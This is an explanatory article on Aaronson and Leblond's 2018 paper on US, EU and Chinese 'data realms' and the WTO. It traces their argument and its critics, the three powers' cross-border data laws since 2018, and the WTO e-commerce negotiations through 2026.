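# Aaronson and Leblond's "Another Digital Divide": data realms and the WTO

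## The 2018 article: its argument and its reception

"Another Digital Divide: The Rise of Data Realms and its Implications for the WTO" is an article by the trade scholars Susan Ariel Aaronson and Patrick Leblond on the rules for moving data between countries. It appeared in the Journal of International Economic Law in June 2018. Aaronson and Leblond define a data realm as a large market that governs data in its own way and uses domestic and foreign policy to gain from the scale of its data. They identify three data realms, which are the United States, the European Union and China. They call every other country a "rule taker", which has to adapt to others' rules because its market is too small to set them. They think this split is both a threat to and an opportunity for the World Trade Organization (WTO), where governments negotiate trade rules and bring disputes about them.

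Aaronson is a research professor of international affairs at George Washington University, where she set up a research centre on digital trade and data governance. Leblond works on trade and economic policy at the University of Ottawa.

### Data, borders and trade rules

Data crosses a border when someone in one country sends it to another for storage, processing or use. In November 2018 Aaronson published a companion paper on her own, *Data Is Different*, which cites the article several times. One of its examples is Strava, a service on which runners and cyclists record their workouts and compare them with other people's around the world. When a runner in Lisbon checks a time against one from Toronto, personal data is exchanged internationally without anyone paying for it. Trade law is poorly suited to such exchanges. Aaronson reports that the US Department of Commerce sorted cross-border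 data flows into four types and found that only one accompanies a sale. The others include government traffic, transfers within a company, and free services such as email and maps. Officials also struggle to tell where data is at a given moment, which makes it hard to distinguish an export from an import or to know whose law applies.

The WTO agreement that comes closest to covering all this is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), under which members open sectors such as finance, telecommunications and computing to one another's suppliers. Governments wrote it before the commercial internet and it does not mention data flows, but WTO dispute bodies have applied it to computer and telecommunications services. The agreement lets governments depart from their commitments for reasons such as protecting privacy or public morals, provided that they distort trade as little as possible.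 It is unclear how far a data rule can go under these exceptions, because governments have brought few disputes that would settle the question.

Data localization is a legal requirement to store or process data inside the country. A foreign app might have to rent servers there before it could sign up users. An adequacy decision is a finding by the European Commission that another country protects personal data well enough for the data to flow there from the EU without further safeguards.

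### The argument

Aaronson and Leblond start from economics. People, firms and governments use data to build services that they deliver over the internet. Because of economies of scale and scope, a provider with a lot of data and several uses for it can often do this better or more cheaply. A government that wants these gains for its own economy has a reason to shape who may collect data and where it may go. Aaronson and Leblond argue that the United States, the European Union and China do this through both domestic and foreign policy.

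In the companion paper, Aaronson describes the United States as using trade agreements to make free data flows the default, the EU as insisting on adequate protection for personal data first, and China as restricting flows and relying on its huge home market. She cites the 2018 article for the point that Chinese officials restrict information to keep society stable and the Communist Party in power. That motive has little to do with scale, so even by the article's own account, a realm can have reasons for its rules that the economic argument doesn't cover.

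Canada, Mexico and Australia have, or want, strong trade with all three markets. Aaronson, citing the article, says they must choose whose approach to follow. If they try to serve more than one market, they pay to meet more than one standard. Developing countries are worse placed, in her view, since they will mostly buy data-driven services and sell few. She also quotes the economist Dan Ciuriak, who worries that because nobody knows how trade rules will affect the data economy, a government that signs a trade agreement with data provisions may not know what it is giving away.

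The last step of the argument concerns the WTO, which may lose its ability to govern trade in data if each realm writes its rules into its own laws and trade deals. Rules already varied in 2018. Of the 75 regional trade agreements with provisions on electronic commerce that the WTO secretariat had examined, 44 dealt with personal data, with very different definitions and obligations. But Aaronson and Leblond also expect the clash to push the three realms to seek common ground through WTO mechanisms, and to give the wider membership an incentive to write new rules.

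Aaronson and Leblond's argument is hard to test as a forecast, because a failure to agree at the WTO would support their claim of a threat and an agreement would support their claim of an opportunity. In their abstract, at least, they give no condition under which one would win over the other. The argument is more useful as an explanation of why talks on data would be both difficult and worth having.

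### A different kind of divide

The title plays on an older phrase. In the 1990s, "digital divide" referred to the idea that the growth of the internet would split the public into digital "haves" and "have-nots", as Just Tech's *Toward People's Community Control of Technology* (2021) summarises it. The obvious remedy was to provide computers and internet connections to those who lacked them.

The divide Aaronson and Leblond describe is between countries, and internet access does not close it. Canada's people are online and its engineers are good, yet Aaronson later named it as a small country that may lack influence over the big technology firms, a problem more broadband would not solve. Poor countries face both this divide and the one in internet access, since Aaronson also lists unstable connections, scarce funding and too few researchers among the obstacles their businesses face.

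Other writers have since used similar terms for somewhat different things. Agarwal and Mishra (2022), in *Addressing the Global Data Divide through Digital Trade Law*, break the "global data divide" into access, regulation and use, so it still includes the older problem of access. IISD (2026), a sustainable development think tank, treats the "data divide" as a matter of who captures the value of data. Aaronson and Leblond emphasize who writes the rules, though their economic premise also commits them to a view about value.

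### Do scale and scope in data make a country richer?

A running app illustrates that premise. Suppose the app tells its users how long a certain hill should take them, and runners' times on the hill have a standard deviation of 60 seconds. If the app averages *n* independent runs, the typical error in its average is 60/√*n* seconds. The error is 6 seconds with 100 runs and 0.6 seconds with 10,000, so an app with 10,000 runs has a clearly better product than a rival with 100. This is an economy of scale in which the benefit is higher quality.

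Economies of scope exist when one producer can make two things for less than two separate producers would spend, or C(*a*, *b*) < C(*a*, 0) + C(0, *b*), where C is the cost of producing given amounts of each. The company behind the running app has already paid to collect its recordings. If a city wants to know where people run so it can plan its paths, the company can tell it for little extra cost, while a newcomer would have to start collecting from nothing. Data suits this unusually well because it can be reused without being depleted.

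Both effects can reinforce themselves. A better app attracts more runners, who provide more data. Aaronson quotes the investor and computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee, who called this a "virtuous circle" and thought the United States and China already had the talent, market share and data to start it.

Three years after the article, though, Aaronson (2021) wrote in *Data is disruptive* that researchers could not yet tell whether scale and scope in data would bring competitive advantage. She was discussing "data sovereignty", the idea that a state should control its citizens' data. She thought officials in China and India may believe that having vast quantities of data gives them an edge, and concluded that such people "may be misguided". Her doubt about the evidence falls well short of a retraction, but it concerns the same gains that the three realms were supposed to be making.

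In the same essay she had no such hesitation about companies. She describes how large platforms turn data into products that generate more data, which maintains their market power. There are several reasons to distrust extending this argument from companies to countries.

The arithmetic of the running app is one of them. Going from 10,000 runs to a million cuts the error from 0.6 seconds to 0.06, a difference no runner will notice. Past some point, more of the same data adds little, and a country of 40 million may be able to reach that point about as well as one of a billion. How soon it comes depends on the task. A service that has to handle rare cases keeps improving for longer, but it then needs variety, which a large home market may not supply. CloudWalk, a Chinese facial-recognition company, had built its system on Chinese faces and wanted a wider range than China had given it. Aaronson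 reports that Zimbabwe's government agreed to send the company a database of its citizens' faces.

Keeping data at home can also reduce its value. Aaronson argues that large stores of data are most useful when people share them and combine them with other data sets, so a government that hoards data may find fewer uses for it even as it accumulates more.

Europe fits the premise least well. Aaronson counted some 25 internet companies that control vast amounts of data, and her breakdown by headquarters lists 13 American firms, nine Chinese, one German and one Japanese. The EU is one of the world's largest markets and has written some of the most influential data rules, but it has hardly any of the companies that were meant to turn scale into advantage.

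The article makes two separate claims. The first is that the three realms gain economically from the size of their data, though by Aaronson's own later account the evidence for this was thin. The second is that the realms can make everyone else adapt to their rules. This depends on the size of their markets, so it would hold even if the first claim were false. A foreign firm that wants European customers must follow European law, whether or not Europe has any successful platforms. The realms would also still diverge if governments kept pursuing economies of scale that do not exist, as they may.

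### Who cites the article, and for what

RePEc, an index of economics research, listed 18 citations of the article on a page it updated on 19 March 2025. Another citation database listed 98 later that year. The gap mostly reflects differences in how the two indexes cover law and policy journals, and the counts don't measure whether anyone has taken up the argument.

Aaronson herself makes the fullest use of the article. Her companion paper takes from it the term "rule takers" and the points about China and about the choice facing Canada, Mexico and Australia. Aaronson and Thomas Struett also list it among the references in *Data Is Divisive* (2020), a history of public comments on electronic commerce.

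An outside citation can engage much less with the article. *Personal data ordering in context*, a 2021 article in Internet Policy Review, cites Aaronson and Leblond alongside two other works from 2018 to support the statement that the United States, the EU and China differ politically over the role of data in the economy and in society. Few would contest that observation, and it does not involve the data realms, the rule takers or the WTO.

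Direct criticism of the article is hard to find, so disagreement with it has to be inferred from other scholars' own classifications of the same subject.

### Other maps of the same three powers

Henry Gao, a trade lawyer at Singapore Management University, sorts the three realms by whose interests come first: the firm's in the United States, the state's in China, and the individual's in the EU. His scheme is neater than Aaronson and Leblond's and explains, as theirs does not, why three governments that all want to gain from data would choose such different rules.

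Arner, Castellano and Selga (2022), in *The Transnational Data Governance Problem*, examine that question in much more depth. They compare three "data governance styles" by the government's attitude to markets, the principle that decides who controls data, and the way the government regulates. The American style treats data as property that a person can sign away by contract. In the European style, people keep certain rights over their personal data whatever contract they have signed. The framework builds on research into varieties of capitalism and national styles of regulation, so they trace the differences to each power's culture, politics and law. If they are right, the three powers are unlikely to negotiate these differences away, because their dispute is only partly about how to divide gains.

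Arner and colleagues also disagree with the 2018 article about when China's approach became distinct. They write that until 2019 China largely followed the American approach to private data at home, while treating the government's own use of data very differently. Aaronson and Leblond had already declared three distinct realms in mid-2018. The accounts differ partly because Aaronson looks mainly at China's control of information and of its borders, while Arner and colleagues look at what companies could do with data inside the country. Arner and colleagues also count the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 among the main parts of China's approach. Still, their account suggests that the Chinese realm was less settled in 2018 than the word "realm" implies.

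Arner and colleagues add that countries become rule takers in two ways. In the "Brussels effect", more governments adopt EU standards as the EU applies its rules and adequacy tests to data that leaves its market. In the "Beijing effect", governments rely on technology and methods of governance developed in China, so a country can become a rule taker by buying equipment, without anyone asking it to change a law.

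They also disagree with Aaronson and Leblond, who had looked to the WTO for a remedy. They call the clash a "wicked problem", one with no single solution, and propose a mix of bilateral deals modelled on the sharing of river water, coalitions that let data flow freely within a sector, and a larger arrangement if governments can manage one. The best outcome they foresee is a "Digital Stability Board", a coordinating body without treaty powers that the G20 group of large economies would set up along the lines of its existing board for financial stability.

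Shaffer (2021), in *Trade Law in a Data-Driven Economy*, also focuses on trade law and distinguishes American, European and Chinese models. He begins with seven risks of a data-driven economy, including companies that take a whole market, surveillance by states and firms, and social polarization. In the 2018 abstract, the realms are competing for economies of scale. In Shaffer's account, governments also have dangers to guard against, and he wants trade rules that make regulation more effective.

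Some more recent work questions whether there are three realms. Bakos, Zaman and Dimitropoulos (2025), in *From the Ashes of the "Empires"*, start from *Digital Empires*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford's book about the same three powers, and ask whether approaches to data governance are converging. Balcázar, Ferracane and Weymouth (2026), in *Data Sovereignty*, sort governments by the instrument they use. Some keep data or its processing at home, while others let data leave once the firm or the destination country has met certain legal conditions. The authors think this difference helps explain why international organizations have struggled to agree on binding rules. A small country can use either instrument, so this grouping does not match the division between realms and rule takers.

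*The Digital Trade Data Heist* (2026), a research paper from the South Centre, an organization of developing countries, does compare three models, but they are models of trade agreements: the one between the United States, Mexico and Canada, the one between the EU and New Zealand, and that of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. The paper leaves out China and treats Mercosur, whose members Aaronson and Leblond would have to class as rule takers, as having its own model. Aaronson had also changed her choice of cases by then. In her 2021 essay she examined the United States, China and India as her three examples of data sovereignty, and she argued that India, unlike most developing countries, has leverage over the giant data companies because its market is large and growing.

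## The three data realms since 2018: the United States, the European Union and China

By the end of 2020 the United States, the European Union and China had each promised, in a trade agreement, to let data cross borders for business. The agreements differed in how far a government could still restrict these transfers and in who would judge whether it had gone too far.

### The United States

The American version leaves governments the least room to restrict data flows. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, which 12 Pacific countries signed in 2016, made free data flows the default. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2017, and the other 11 countries kept the clause in a successor agreement, the CPTPP. The United States then put similar language into the USMCA, its 2018 agreement with Mexico and Canada. When Aaronson surveyed trade agreements that November, only the CPTPP and the USMCA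 had binding data-flow clauses that governments could enforce through disputes. Both also banned governments from requiring companies to use local servers, and required each country to have some form of online privacy protection.

The US agreement with Japan, which took effect in 2020, has a similar clause. A government may restrict data flows for a legitimate public policy goal only if the restriction is necessary, goes no further than the goal requires and is not disguised protectionism, according to the text in the NUS Centre for International Law's *Selected provisions CPTPP USDTA RCEP* (2023). Suppose that, to prevent leaks, Japan banned hospitals from sending patient records abroad. The United States could object that the ban goes too far because encryption would prevent the leaks just as well.

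On national security, however, the USMCA lets each government decide for itself what its essential security interests require. The United States now cites security as its reason for restricting exports of data.

In February 2024 President Biden ordered the Department of Justice to stop rival governments from acquiring Americans' sensitive data in bulk through ordinary commerce. The department's resulting rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), took effect on 8 April 2025. It names six "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also applies to "covered persons" elsewhere, such as a Berlin software company that is half owned by a Beijing company, or a foreign contractor who works for either company.

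The rule applies only above certain amounts of data, counted over 12 months. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Issues Final Rule to Address Urgent National Security Risks*, a fact sheet, gives these thresholds:

| Kind of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other molecular data, such as a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric data, such as faces and voice prints | 1,000 people |
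| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial records | 10,000 people |
| Identifiers, such as social security numbers | 100,000 people |

Data counts toward the minimum even if it is encrypted or the names are removed. There is no minimum for location data from listed government sites, or for data that a seller markets as being about government staff.

A company whose running app collects precise location data from 2,000 American phones may not sell that data to an advertising firm in Shanghai. It may hire a Shanghai contractor to maintain its database, but only if it meets government security requirements such as encryption and limits on access. If it sells the data to a firm in Brazil, the contract must forbid the buyer from passing it on to a country of concern. Even contractors may not have access to bulk genomic data. The rule exempts ordinary banking and telecommunications,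 routine transfers within a multinational company, and some medical research. Deliberate violations can be punished by up to 20 years in prison.

The fitness service Strava shows why attitudes changed. Aaronson used it in 2018 as an example of a business that needs data to move freely. Licata (2026) recalls in *Closing the Front Door* that Strava published a map of its users' activity that same year, which revealed soldiers' running routes around bases in Afghanistan and Syria. Researchers at Duke University, posing as foreign buyers, later bought records on nearly 30,000 members of the US armed forces from American data brokers. The purchases were legal and cost between 12 and 32 cents a record.

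The rule's practical effect is less clear. The department began enforcing it on 9 July 2025, according to the law firm Proskauer's *DOJ Begins Enforcement of New Data Security Program* (2025). But Licata, a former deputy head of the unit that runs the programme, wrote in August 2026 that it had "largely remained inert" since the department published its guidance in April 2025. The administration's budget request for 2027 contained no money for the programme, although the department had estimated that it needed about $15 million a year. Licata is obviously attached to the programme and is arguing for more funding, but the lack of money in the budget request supports that assessment. Private plaintiffs have been more active. They can't sue under the rule itself, so they have used an older law against intercepting communications, and in June 2026 a federal judge in Illinois allowed one such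 case to proceed, the law firm White & Case (2026) reports.

The United States restricts its own exports to rivals but asks other countries to keep their data flowing. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), a guide from an association of technology companies, compares ten "agreements on reciprocal trade" that the second Trump administration has concluded. Malaysia signed one of the earliest on 26 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Malaysia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. In eight of the ten, the partner promises to let business data move across "trusted borders". The clause doesn't define a trusted border, but the American one probably qualifies and the Chinese one may not. Jordan's agreement is more explicit, allowing the United States to withdraw if Jordan signs a digital trade deal with a country that endangers essential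 American interests.

Five partners also promise to recognise the United States as having adequate data protection, though Ecuador promises only to try to do so by the end of 2026. Adequacy is an EU mechanism, under which the European Commission examines a country's laws before granting recognition. These governments have instead promised it as part of a tariff deal.

The agreements are also looser than the USMCA. A government that thinks its partner has broken one should normally ask for consultations, and can then act under its own law. With Bangladesh, the United States may simply raise its tariffs again. Each agreement takes effect only after both sides complete their legal procedures and notify each other, so a partner that has signed may not yet have changed its data law.

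In 2018 Aaronson could describe the American approach as free flow of data by default, with exceptions. The United States still asks this of its partners, but whether it allows transfers of its own citizens' most sensitive data now depends on the destination.

### The European Union

In February 2018 the European Commission published model clauses for future trade agreements. The clauses commit both sides to cross-border data flows and ban data localization, but let each side adopt the privacy safeguards it "deems appropriate". If the hospitals in the earlier example were French and the ban protected patients' privacy, a trading partner's argument about encryption would fail. Aaronson said at the time that the EU had made clear nobody could challenge its data protection as a barrier to trade.

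No trade agreement in force contained these clauses in 2018. The EU has since put versions of them into its agreements with the United Kingdom and New Zealand, and into a protocol with Japan that took effect in July 2024. It concluded negotiations on a digital trade agreement with South Korea in March 2025 and signed one with Singapore in May 2025.

The EU's main source of leverage is its power to decide whether another country's data protection is adequate. In 2018 Aaronson described the process as opaque, slow and expensive. A country has to set up an independent data protection agency, for instance, which is hard for a government with little money or expertise. Without an adequacy decision, European companies that send personal data to that country need other legal arrangements, such as contracts with Commission-approved standard clauses.

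The United States has been the hardest test of this leverage. It has no general federal privacy law but is home to most of the big platforms that Europeans use. The Commission has three times declared American protection adequate for companies that sign up to a set of privacy principles. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, struck down the first arrangement, Safe Harbor, in 2015. It struck down the second, Privacy Shield, in 2020 in *Schrems II*, a case named after the Austrian activist Max Schrems. Both times the court objected to American surveillance and to how little Europeans could do about it (see the law firm WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025).

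The current arrangement, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. To get it, President Biden signed an executive order limiting surveillance, and the United States set up a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision approving the framework, but the judges refused on 3 September 2025. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework*, they accepted, among other things, that the new review court provides judicial oversight after American agencies have collected data.

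Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025. According to the court's notice of the appeal, he wants it to overturn the judgment and annul the adequacy decision, or to send the case back to the General Court. The law firm Baker McKenzie still listed the case as under appeal in January 2026.

The Framework could still end even if Latombe loses. The General Court assessed American law as it stood in 2023 and added that the Commission can suspend, amend or repeal its decision if that law changes, as reported in Engadget's *European court rules in favor of the latest US and EU data*. Since the safeguards rest on an executive order, a president could change them without Congress. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, calls the Framework "politically fragile" for a similar reason.

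Adequacy appears to give the EU real but limited power over another realm. The EU got the United States to create a new complaints body, which few trading partners could have done, but not to pass a privacy law. After each defeat in court, the Commission negotiated a replacement arrangement, because cutting off data flows to the United States would have hurt European businesses too.

Of the three realms, the EU has stayed closest to its 2018 description. Its main addition is the Data Act's rule on non-personal data. Since September 2025, cloud providers have had to take steps to prevent foreign governments from unlawfully accessing such data held in the EU. This rule goes beyond privacy to cover trade secrets and security.

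### China

China already controlled data at home and at its borders in 2018. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, required operators of critical infrastructure to store personal and other important data in the country. It did not yet have a general system for deciding which data could leave. China was also negotiating the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), a trade agreement with 15 other Asian and Pacific countries, and Aaronson doubted that China would accept a binding promise to let data flow freely.

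China and 14 other countries signed RCEP in 2020, after India had left the talks. They agreed not to block data transfers for business, but a government can restrict them whenever it considers this necessary for a legitimate public policy, and the others may not dispute a restriction that it attributes to its essential security. In the hospital example, China could ban the transfers on either ground and no panel could overrule it. China applied in 2021 to join the CPTPP, where it would face the stricter American test.

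China supplied the missing system with two laws in 2021. The Data Security Law ranks data by its importance to national security and the economy, and it forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official permission. Like the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Personal Information Protection Law gives people rights over their data and sets conditions for sending it abroad. An exporter had to pass a government security assessment, sign a standard contract with the recipient or obtain a certificate. These basic laws came three years after the 2018 article, which supports Arner and colleagues' view that the Chinese realm was still taking shape when Aaronson and Leblond described it.

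Foreign companies found the system expensive, which Adebayo (2024), in *Case Studies*, connects to a fall in foreign investment. In September 2023 regulators proposed to exempt data that companies need for purposes such as hotel bookings and managing staff, as well as any company that exported fewer than 10,000 people's information in a year. Adebayo interprets the proposal as an attempt to win investors back.

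The final rules, from March 2024, went further and let a company that isn't a critical infrastructure operator export ordinary personal information on up to 100,000 people a year without any of the three procedures. Above that it needs a contract or a certificate, and above a million people it needs a security assessment. Sensitive information, such as medical records, has no general exemption for small amounts, and the assessment starts at 10,000 people. The rules therefore place little burden on a hotel chain that sends a guest's booking to its head office in Paris, but they still burden a hospital group that sends patient files there. Detailed rules for the certificates took effect in January 2026.

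This was a substantial relief for business, but it did not reduce the government's authority. Officials still decide what counts as "important data", which always requires an assessment, and can widen the category when they like. China's data export rules have come to look more like other countries', but its controls on information inside the country, which Aaronson and Leblond traced to the Communist Party's wish to stay in power, have no counterpart in the GDPR.

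### How sealed are the realms?

Reading the laws reveals little about where data actually goes. Gamero-Garrido, Singh and colleagues (2025) measured part of this for Europe in *Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU*. In August 2022 they loaded the most popular websites in 19 EU countries through home internet connections on more than 1,000 networks. A web page usually fetches material from many other servers, including those of trackers that follow people between sites, so the researchers recorded these too.

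The researchers then looked up the servers' locations in a database and checked them by timing the servers' replies. If a supposedly American server answers a computer in Warsaw within 20 milliseconds, it is almost certainly somewhere closer, and the researchers accepted a location in the United States only if the reply took at least 65 milliseconds. Of 9,592 test connections to servers that the database had placed in countries without an adequacy decision, 8,214 got replies too fast for those locations. The researchers then ran more timings from inside the suspected countries and checked the servers' names for location clues, which left 247 server addresses.

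On average, 2.3% of the servers that reached users in an EU country were in a country without an adequacy decision. For known trackers the figure was 1.4%. Belgium had the lowest share of such servers, at 0.1%, and Poland the highest, at 4.6%. The United States was the most common destination, followed by Turkey and Russia. Half of the tracker connections from Finland to Russia came from visits to VK, a Russian social network.

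These numbers are low, but they are weak evidence that the law keeps data in Europe. Companies also put servers near their users to make pages load faster, and Gamero-Garrido and colleagues say they can't separate this motive from compliance. Their method also errs on the side of missing servers. In a trial with 200 connections to machines known to be in the United States, it confirmed 170. A server outside the approved countries doesn't prove a violation either, because the GDPR allows such transfers under approved contracts.

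The survey is also out of date. The United States had no adequacy decision in 2022, and many of the American servers would now count as being in an approved country if their owners have joined the Data Privacy Framework. More importantly, the study recorded where a browser's request was answered, which may not be where the data ends up. A request answered by an Amazon server in Frankfurt counts as European, even if the website's owner later sends a copy of the data to Virginia.

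The American barrier against China has gaps. Licata reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, found 33 data brokers that had told California they sold or shared data in 2025 with "foreign actors" tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Some of this may have been legal, since the federal rule took effect only in April and applies only above minimum amounts. But the brokers' willingness to disclose it on an official form suggests they may not have been very worried.

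Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, writes that American firms build data sets for training AI and sell them to Chinese laboratories, which use them to improve their models. The Justice Department's rule is about personal and government-related data, so it would probably not cover a training set of expert-written maths problems.

### Further apart, or closer together?

Adebayo saw signs of convergence in late 2023, when China proposed to relax its rules on data exports and the United States, a few weeks later, withdrew its proposals for free data flows at the WTO. Since then the two countries' rules have grown more alike, mainly on security. The Department of Justice's official page on the American programme, *Data Security*, describes its rules as "effectively export controls", and China's are much the same. Both governments sort data by sensitivity and count the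 people it covers, and both apply strict rules to health records once they cover 10,000 people.

The American rule still differs from China's in that it targets six countries and leaves most other trade in data alone, while China's thresholds apply to transfers to any country. A company in Canada could therefore receive a million Americans' health records without a government review, provided that it isn't a covered person and that any sale contract forbids it to pass them on to a country of concern, but it could not receive a million Chinese patients' records without a review.

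Europe's concern overlaps with both. The Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield because of what a foreign government's intelligence agencies could do with Europeans' data, and the Justice Department has the same complaint about China. But the court was protecting individuals, who can sometimes sue and win. Licata argues that individual rights don't solve the American problem, because a rival can use a bulk data set to learn where troops gather even if each person in it agreed to the collection. On trade, the three realms are about as far apart as they were in 2018, and the United States and the EU now compete to have other countries adopt their versions of adequacy.

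The turn to security also changes the economic argument in the 2018 article. Aaronson and Leblond thought the realms wanted the benefits of large amounts of data for themselves. The Justice Department lists AI development, along with espionage and blackmail, among the things rival governments could do with Americans' data. By that reasoning, a government may restrict data to keep a competitor from amassing large amounts of it, even if the government gains no data itself.

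## The WTO talks on digital trade: what the article foresaw and what happened

Aaronson and Leblond saw the split between the data realms as both a threat to the WTO and an opportunity for it. Almost any outcome of the digital trade talks would fit one or the other, so the talks test the argument only if the threat and the opportunity each depend on a stated condition.

It is fair to say the opportunity was realized if a WTO rule on data flows binds all three powers, or at least if their proposals grow more alike over time. An agreement on electronic signatures wouldn't count, because the realms never disagreed much about those. The threat was realized only if a realm took data flows off the WTO's agenda because of its quarrel with another realm. Failure to agree on data isn't enough, because it might just reflect the WTO's general difficulty in reaching agreements. Its members have failed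 to agree on agriculture for almost two decades.

### The talks begin

The talks were already under way when the article appeared, so it did not predict them. In December 2017, at a ministerial conference in Buenos Aires, the United States and 70 other members launched the Joint Statement Initiative to explore negotiations on electronic commerce. Sukumar and Basu (2025) recount in *The China Gambit* that the WTO had until then handled the subject in a work programme for all members, which had failed to produce rules. The new talks were plurilateral, meaning the result would bind only the members that joined.

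By June 2024 the talks had grown to 91 members, which accounted for more than 90% of world trade, according to IISD's *WTO Joint Initiative on E-Commerce State of Play* (2024). All three realms took part. India and South Africa stayed out because they object to plurilateral negotiations at the WTO.

The realms began the talks in 2019 with positions much like those in their own trade agreements. The United States proposed to ban governments from blocking data transfers or requiring local servers, as in the USMCA. The EU proposed similar bans but wanted each government to remain free to adopt the privacy safeguards it thought appropriate. China focused on trade in goods ordered online. It wanted to discuss data flows further before negotiating on them, and insisted that these flows be subject to security requirements and each country's own laws.

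A compromise was conceivable, since RCEP's data clause and the EU's model clauses both let each government decide what privacy requires. A similar WTO clause would have committed the United States, the EU and China to very little, but it would have given them a common text on data. In December 2020 the negotiators circulated a consolidated draft that still included limits on data localization.

### The American reversal

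In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for the proposals on data flows, data localization and source code. The source code proposal would have stopped governments from forcing companies to disclose their code. Less than a month later the United States also dropped its digital trade proposals in the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, a group it had set up.

The official reason was that the United States needed "policy space". Congress and several agencies were considering new rules for large technology companies, according to a summary by Aaronson's Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub, and the US Trade Representative, Katherine Tai, did not want to sign international commitments that might interfere with those rules.

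Sukumar and Basu think China was a large part of the reason for the US withdrawal. They made a timeline of statements and policy documents that the White House, the Trade Representative and the Department of Commerce issued between 2020 and 2024, alongside domestic restrictions on data and seven informal initiatives, including the G7's work on "data free flow with trust". They found that officials withdrew from binding rules, restricted data at home and sought out like-minded partners in the same period that they were warning about Chinese access to data. China was in the WTO talks, so any promise of free data flows that the United States made there would have applied to China too, whereas an informal arrangement would create no such obligation.

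A timeline can show that these events happened around the same time, but not that one caused another. Some of the most direct evidence also dates from after the withdrawal. President Biden's order on sensitive data and Tai's remarks connecting it to the withdrawal both came in February 2024, when officials already had a decision to defend. Sukumar and Basu also overstate one link. They write that the G7's Hiroshima communiqué came out "only days before" the withdrawal, but their own timeline dates it to May 2023, five months earlier.

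Their best evidence is that the United States still refused to endorse the text in July 2024, after the negotiators had removed data flows from it. The United States wanted a broader exception for essential security, and a government worried only about regulating its own platforms would have had little reason to insist on that.

Sukumar and Basu accept that concerns about competition and workers' rights also contributed to the reversal, but their findings don't show how much. If the main motive was domestic regulation, the reversal provides little evidence about data realms. If the main motive was China, the reversal comes close to meeting the condition for the threat, and it came from the realm that had pressed hardest for free data flows.

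### Do binding data rules belong in trade agreements?

The withdrawal started an argument among people who all want more regulation of technology companies. Lori Wallach and Daniel Rangel, who campaign for different trade rules, defended it, arguing that the proposals would have constrained American policy on privacy, competition and AI. Aaronson (2024), in *Americans Benefit From WTO Rules Governing the Free Flow of Data*, replied that the United States would have lost no policy space, because trade agreements contain exceptions for privacy and security and a government can regulate at home while it negotiates abroad. She remarked that "policy space" sounded like India's reason for staying out of the talks.

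She also argued for WTO rules. Countries have signed many digital trade agreements with different provisions, which leaves companies and users unsure which rules apply. Barriers to trade in computer services rose gradually between 2014 and 2024, according to an index kept by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Developers who train AI on material scraped from the web get a poor picture of people who are rarely online. In her view, these developers need access to more of the world's data, which requires a multilateral agreement.

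The last point is the weakest. Aaronson cites figures showing that about a third of the world's people had never used the internet by 2022. A trade rule can let existing data move, but much of the data developers lack about these people doesn't exist yet.

Wallach and Rangel, writing with Jai Vipra, make the opposing case in *The Digital Trade Data Heist*. They think the exceptions are too weak to rely on, especially in agreements modelled on the USMCA. Trade rules are enforced with sanctions, and a country can change them only if every other signatory agrees, so a later parliament can't repeal them as it could a domestic law. They quote Tai, who said it would be "policy suicide" to accept strict international rules before the United States had its own on privacy and security.

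Aaronson and Leblond also list American measures that conflict with a ban on regulating data flows. They write that California requires companies to store records of reproductive and gender-affirming care inside the state, and that Montana forbids storing genetic and biometric data in countries under American sanctions. Their list includes a proposed federal rule that would make cloud companies keep government data in the United States. That rule would have been unlikely to face a challenge at the WTO, because the negotiated text excludes government procurement and information that companies hold for a government.

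California's law shows where the two sides differ. If a foreign cloud company lost hospital customers because of where its servers are, the company's government could challenge the law under a clause like the USMCA's. The United States could invoke an exception, as Aaronson says, but it might lose, as her opponents say. Under a clause like the EU's, the law would be much safer from challenge, but the company would have little of the certainty that Aaronson wants trade rules to provide.

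Much of this quarrel is about the American model of data clause. *The Digital Trade Data Heist* treats the agreement between the EU and New Zealand as leaving governments more room to regulate. The EU's example supports Tai on timing, because the EU adopted the GDPR before it offered trading partners its model clauses. But Congress has still not passed a general privacy law, and while a country waits for one, others may write the international rules.

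### The text of July 2024

In July 2024 the negotiators released a "stabilised" text of the Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which left out data flows, data localization and source code. The Hinrich Foundation, which researches trade, counted 82 WTO members supporting the text, including China and the EU but not the United States.

The remaining provisions are useful but modest. Suppose a runner in Lisbon signs up for a Canadian app. Canada and the EU both support the Agreement, so once it is in force, Portugal could not normally treat the contract as invalid just because it is electronic. Neither side could charge customs duties on the recordings. But the Agreement would not give the company a right to send those recordings to a server in Toronto. If Portugal made the company keep them in Europe, Canada would have to look for a remedy in another agreement.

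The article on personal data in the text attached to the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) leaves each realm's approach to privacy roughly unchanged. It requires every party to have a legal framework that protects the people who use electronic commerce. Either a comprehensive privacy law or a set of laws for particular sectors is enough, so both the European and the American approaches would pass. The parties "should encourage" ways of making their systems compatible, which may include one government's decision to recognise another's results, as the EU's adequacy decisions already do.

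The article on internet access is even weaker. The parties recognise the benefit of letting people use the lawful online services of their choice, but no party has to adopt or change any measure as a result, so China can sign without relaxing its controls on information.

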